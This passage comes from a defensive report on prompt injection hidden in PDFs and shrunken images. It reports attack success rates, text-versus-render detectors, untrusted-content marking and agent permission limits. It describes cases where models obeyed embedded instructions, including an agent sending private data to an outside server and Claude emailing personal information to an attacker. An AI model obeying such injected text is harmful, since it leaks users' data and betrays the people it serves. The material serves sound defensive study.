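| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

A model can report an instruction without obeying it. When the researchers put the pictures on web pages, two AI agents took a relevant action about 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent at baseline.

The most effective size, 64 pixels across, is also far too small for reading a document, because a line of 65 letters would have less than one pixel per letter. The risk to PDFs is therefore more likely to come from pictures that a service shrinks separately than from whole pages. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports a higher success rate for an attack that repeatedly adjusts the image in response to the model's answers. This attack averaged 84.5 per cent across several degrees of shrinking, compared with 32.1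 per cent for fixed attacks.

Blurring or compressing the pictures made almost no difference in Zhao and colleagues' tests. They had more success with a detector that compares the large image with nine smaller versions and rejects it if new words consistently appear. It cut the attack success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent, and from 42.5 to 15.0 per cent after the attacker had one chance to adapt. It rejected none of the 110 harmless images in the two tests, a small sample.

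### Comparing the text with the image

A detector can similarly compare a PDF's stored text with its rendered page. Both are worth keeping because, as Thienpreecha and Subramanian explain, a detector that checks only the stored text may miss an attack in the pixels, while one that uses only OCR may miss hidden objects in the file.

PhantomLint makes part of this comparison, but only for passages that already look like injections. Liu and Ming propose a more general check as a long-term defence, though they did not build one. A full version could work like this:

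1. Extract the stored text with its positions.
2. Render each page and recover its words separately from the image.
3. Match the two by position, ignoring harmless differences such as ligatures and hyphens at line breaks.
4. Sort what remains into words found only in the file, words found only on the page, words that differ in the same place, and words in a different order.

These differences can be judged by Liu and Ming's two conditions, soundness (no important claim is added) and completeness (none is lost). A hidden paragraph breaks soundness, and a clause that the extractor drops breaks completeness. Changing "$1,400,000" to "$400" breaks both, because a false amount replaces the true one.

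Reading the page as an image makes it much harder for an attacker to break soundness with invisible text, but misreading a digit can still break it by accident. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 left tables out, the result was incomplete even though nobody had altered the file. Liu and Ming apply the same conditions to the model's final answer, because a model can receive accurate text and still omit an important exception from its summary.

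#### How many differences would be false alarms?

OCR errors limit how strict the comparison can be. If a model copies each important string correctly with probability *a*, the chance of at least one false mismatch among *n* strings is:

`1 − aⁿ`

Suppose an invoice contains 40 dates, amounts and reference numbers. The accuracy figures below come from Zhang and colleagues' copying test.

| Model | Accuracy on strings with digits or addresses | Chance of at least one false mismatch in 40 |
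|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 99.6% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.3% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.7% | 95% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in every string. In the test they were concentrated in long numbers, so an invoice with short amounts should produce fewer errors. A poor scan would probably produce more errors than the clean pages in the test. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on these strings, which suggests that a strict comparison is becoming practical with the best models, though they cost more.

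#### Who decides which differences are legitimate?

The PDF standard allows the stored text to differ from the page, so it can't determine which differences are acceptable. The file's author can't be relied on to decide either, because the author may be the attacker. Liu and Ming make the document-processing system responsible for deciding which differences to accept and for blocking changes that nobody has checked. In practice, the organisation running the system has to set those rules, since it knows what the text is for.

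A library searching old scans should accept an invisible OCR layer with a few spelling mistakes, but a company paying invoices should not accept any difference in the amount or the bank account. ActualText that supplies the letter in a decorative capital agrees with the page, while a replacement that turns "SAFE" into "FRAUD" does not. A picture description has no printed words to match, so the system could keep it but label it as a description.

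If an important value differs between the stored text and the OCR output, someone has to check it rather than let the system automatically trust the image. An attacker may have changed the stored text, or the OCR may have misread a good page.

Altered text still misled GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through APIs that supply both the extracted text and the page image, so giving a model both versions does not replace comparing them. Even a perfect comparison would miss a visible instruction, because it appears in both versions.

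### Limiting the damage

#### Marking the document as untrusted

A developer can tell the model where the document begins and ends, and that it may use the contents as evidence but must not follow instructions in them. Liu and colleagues did this throughout their experiment with 191 sources, but five of the six models still obeyed the marker and formatting commands in 62 to 98 per cent of text trials. The sixth, Haiku 5.5, obeyed them in about 5 per cent or fewer.

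The researchers did not run the same trials without the warning, so they can't say how much it helped. The commands were also harmless, and models might more firmly resist a request to send money. But in another test, Qwen obeyed nearly all such commands in text even when the user had explicitly told it not to. Marking takes little effort and is worth doing, but a developer shouldn't rely on it alone, and it doesn't help with false information.

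#### Restricting what an agent may do

Limits enforced outside the model still apply when it follows an injected instruction. An agent that summarises contracts doesn't need to send email, and without email access it can't leak a client's details that way. When Xiong and colleagues got Claude to send personal information to an attacker, the user had already authorised the email tool.

Park describes Pandora, an experimental Trend Micro agent that could run any code and connect to the internet. Code in a Word document made it send private data to an outside server. Park also got ChatGPT to run code from a document, but only after someone had turned on a feature that is normally off. Park recommends blocking connections to unverified addresses, but warns that attackers can get around blocklists by using well-known websites they have compromised. A short list of permitted destinations would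 be harder to evade.

Zhang and colleagues note that controls on an agent's permissions and information flow can offer stronger, sometimes provable, guarantees than defences inside the model. These controls take more work to build because a developer has to decide which data may reach which tool. A rule strict enough to stop an attack may also block a legitimate task.

These limits protect against harmful actions but not against wrong answers. An agent with no tools can still give a manager the wrong governing law for a contract. If the answer will lead to a payment or a signature, the person approving the payment or signing should see the relevant part of the original page, because a summary based on the wrong text will repeat the error.

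#### Showing users the extracted text

A user who can see what the model received may notice the difference. Turrin found the hidden promotion in the RWA.io report this way. A changed number is harder to spot without comparing the text with the page.

People are unlikely to compare 120 pages line by line, so a service could show only the differences, or put each important value beside a picture of the place it came from. An accounts clerk could then check "$400" against the printed amount in a few seconds. The same display could show whether the service had read the page images or only the stored text. Gemini's web chat apparently switched between the two without notifying users.
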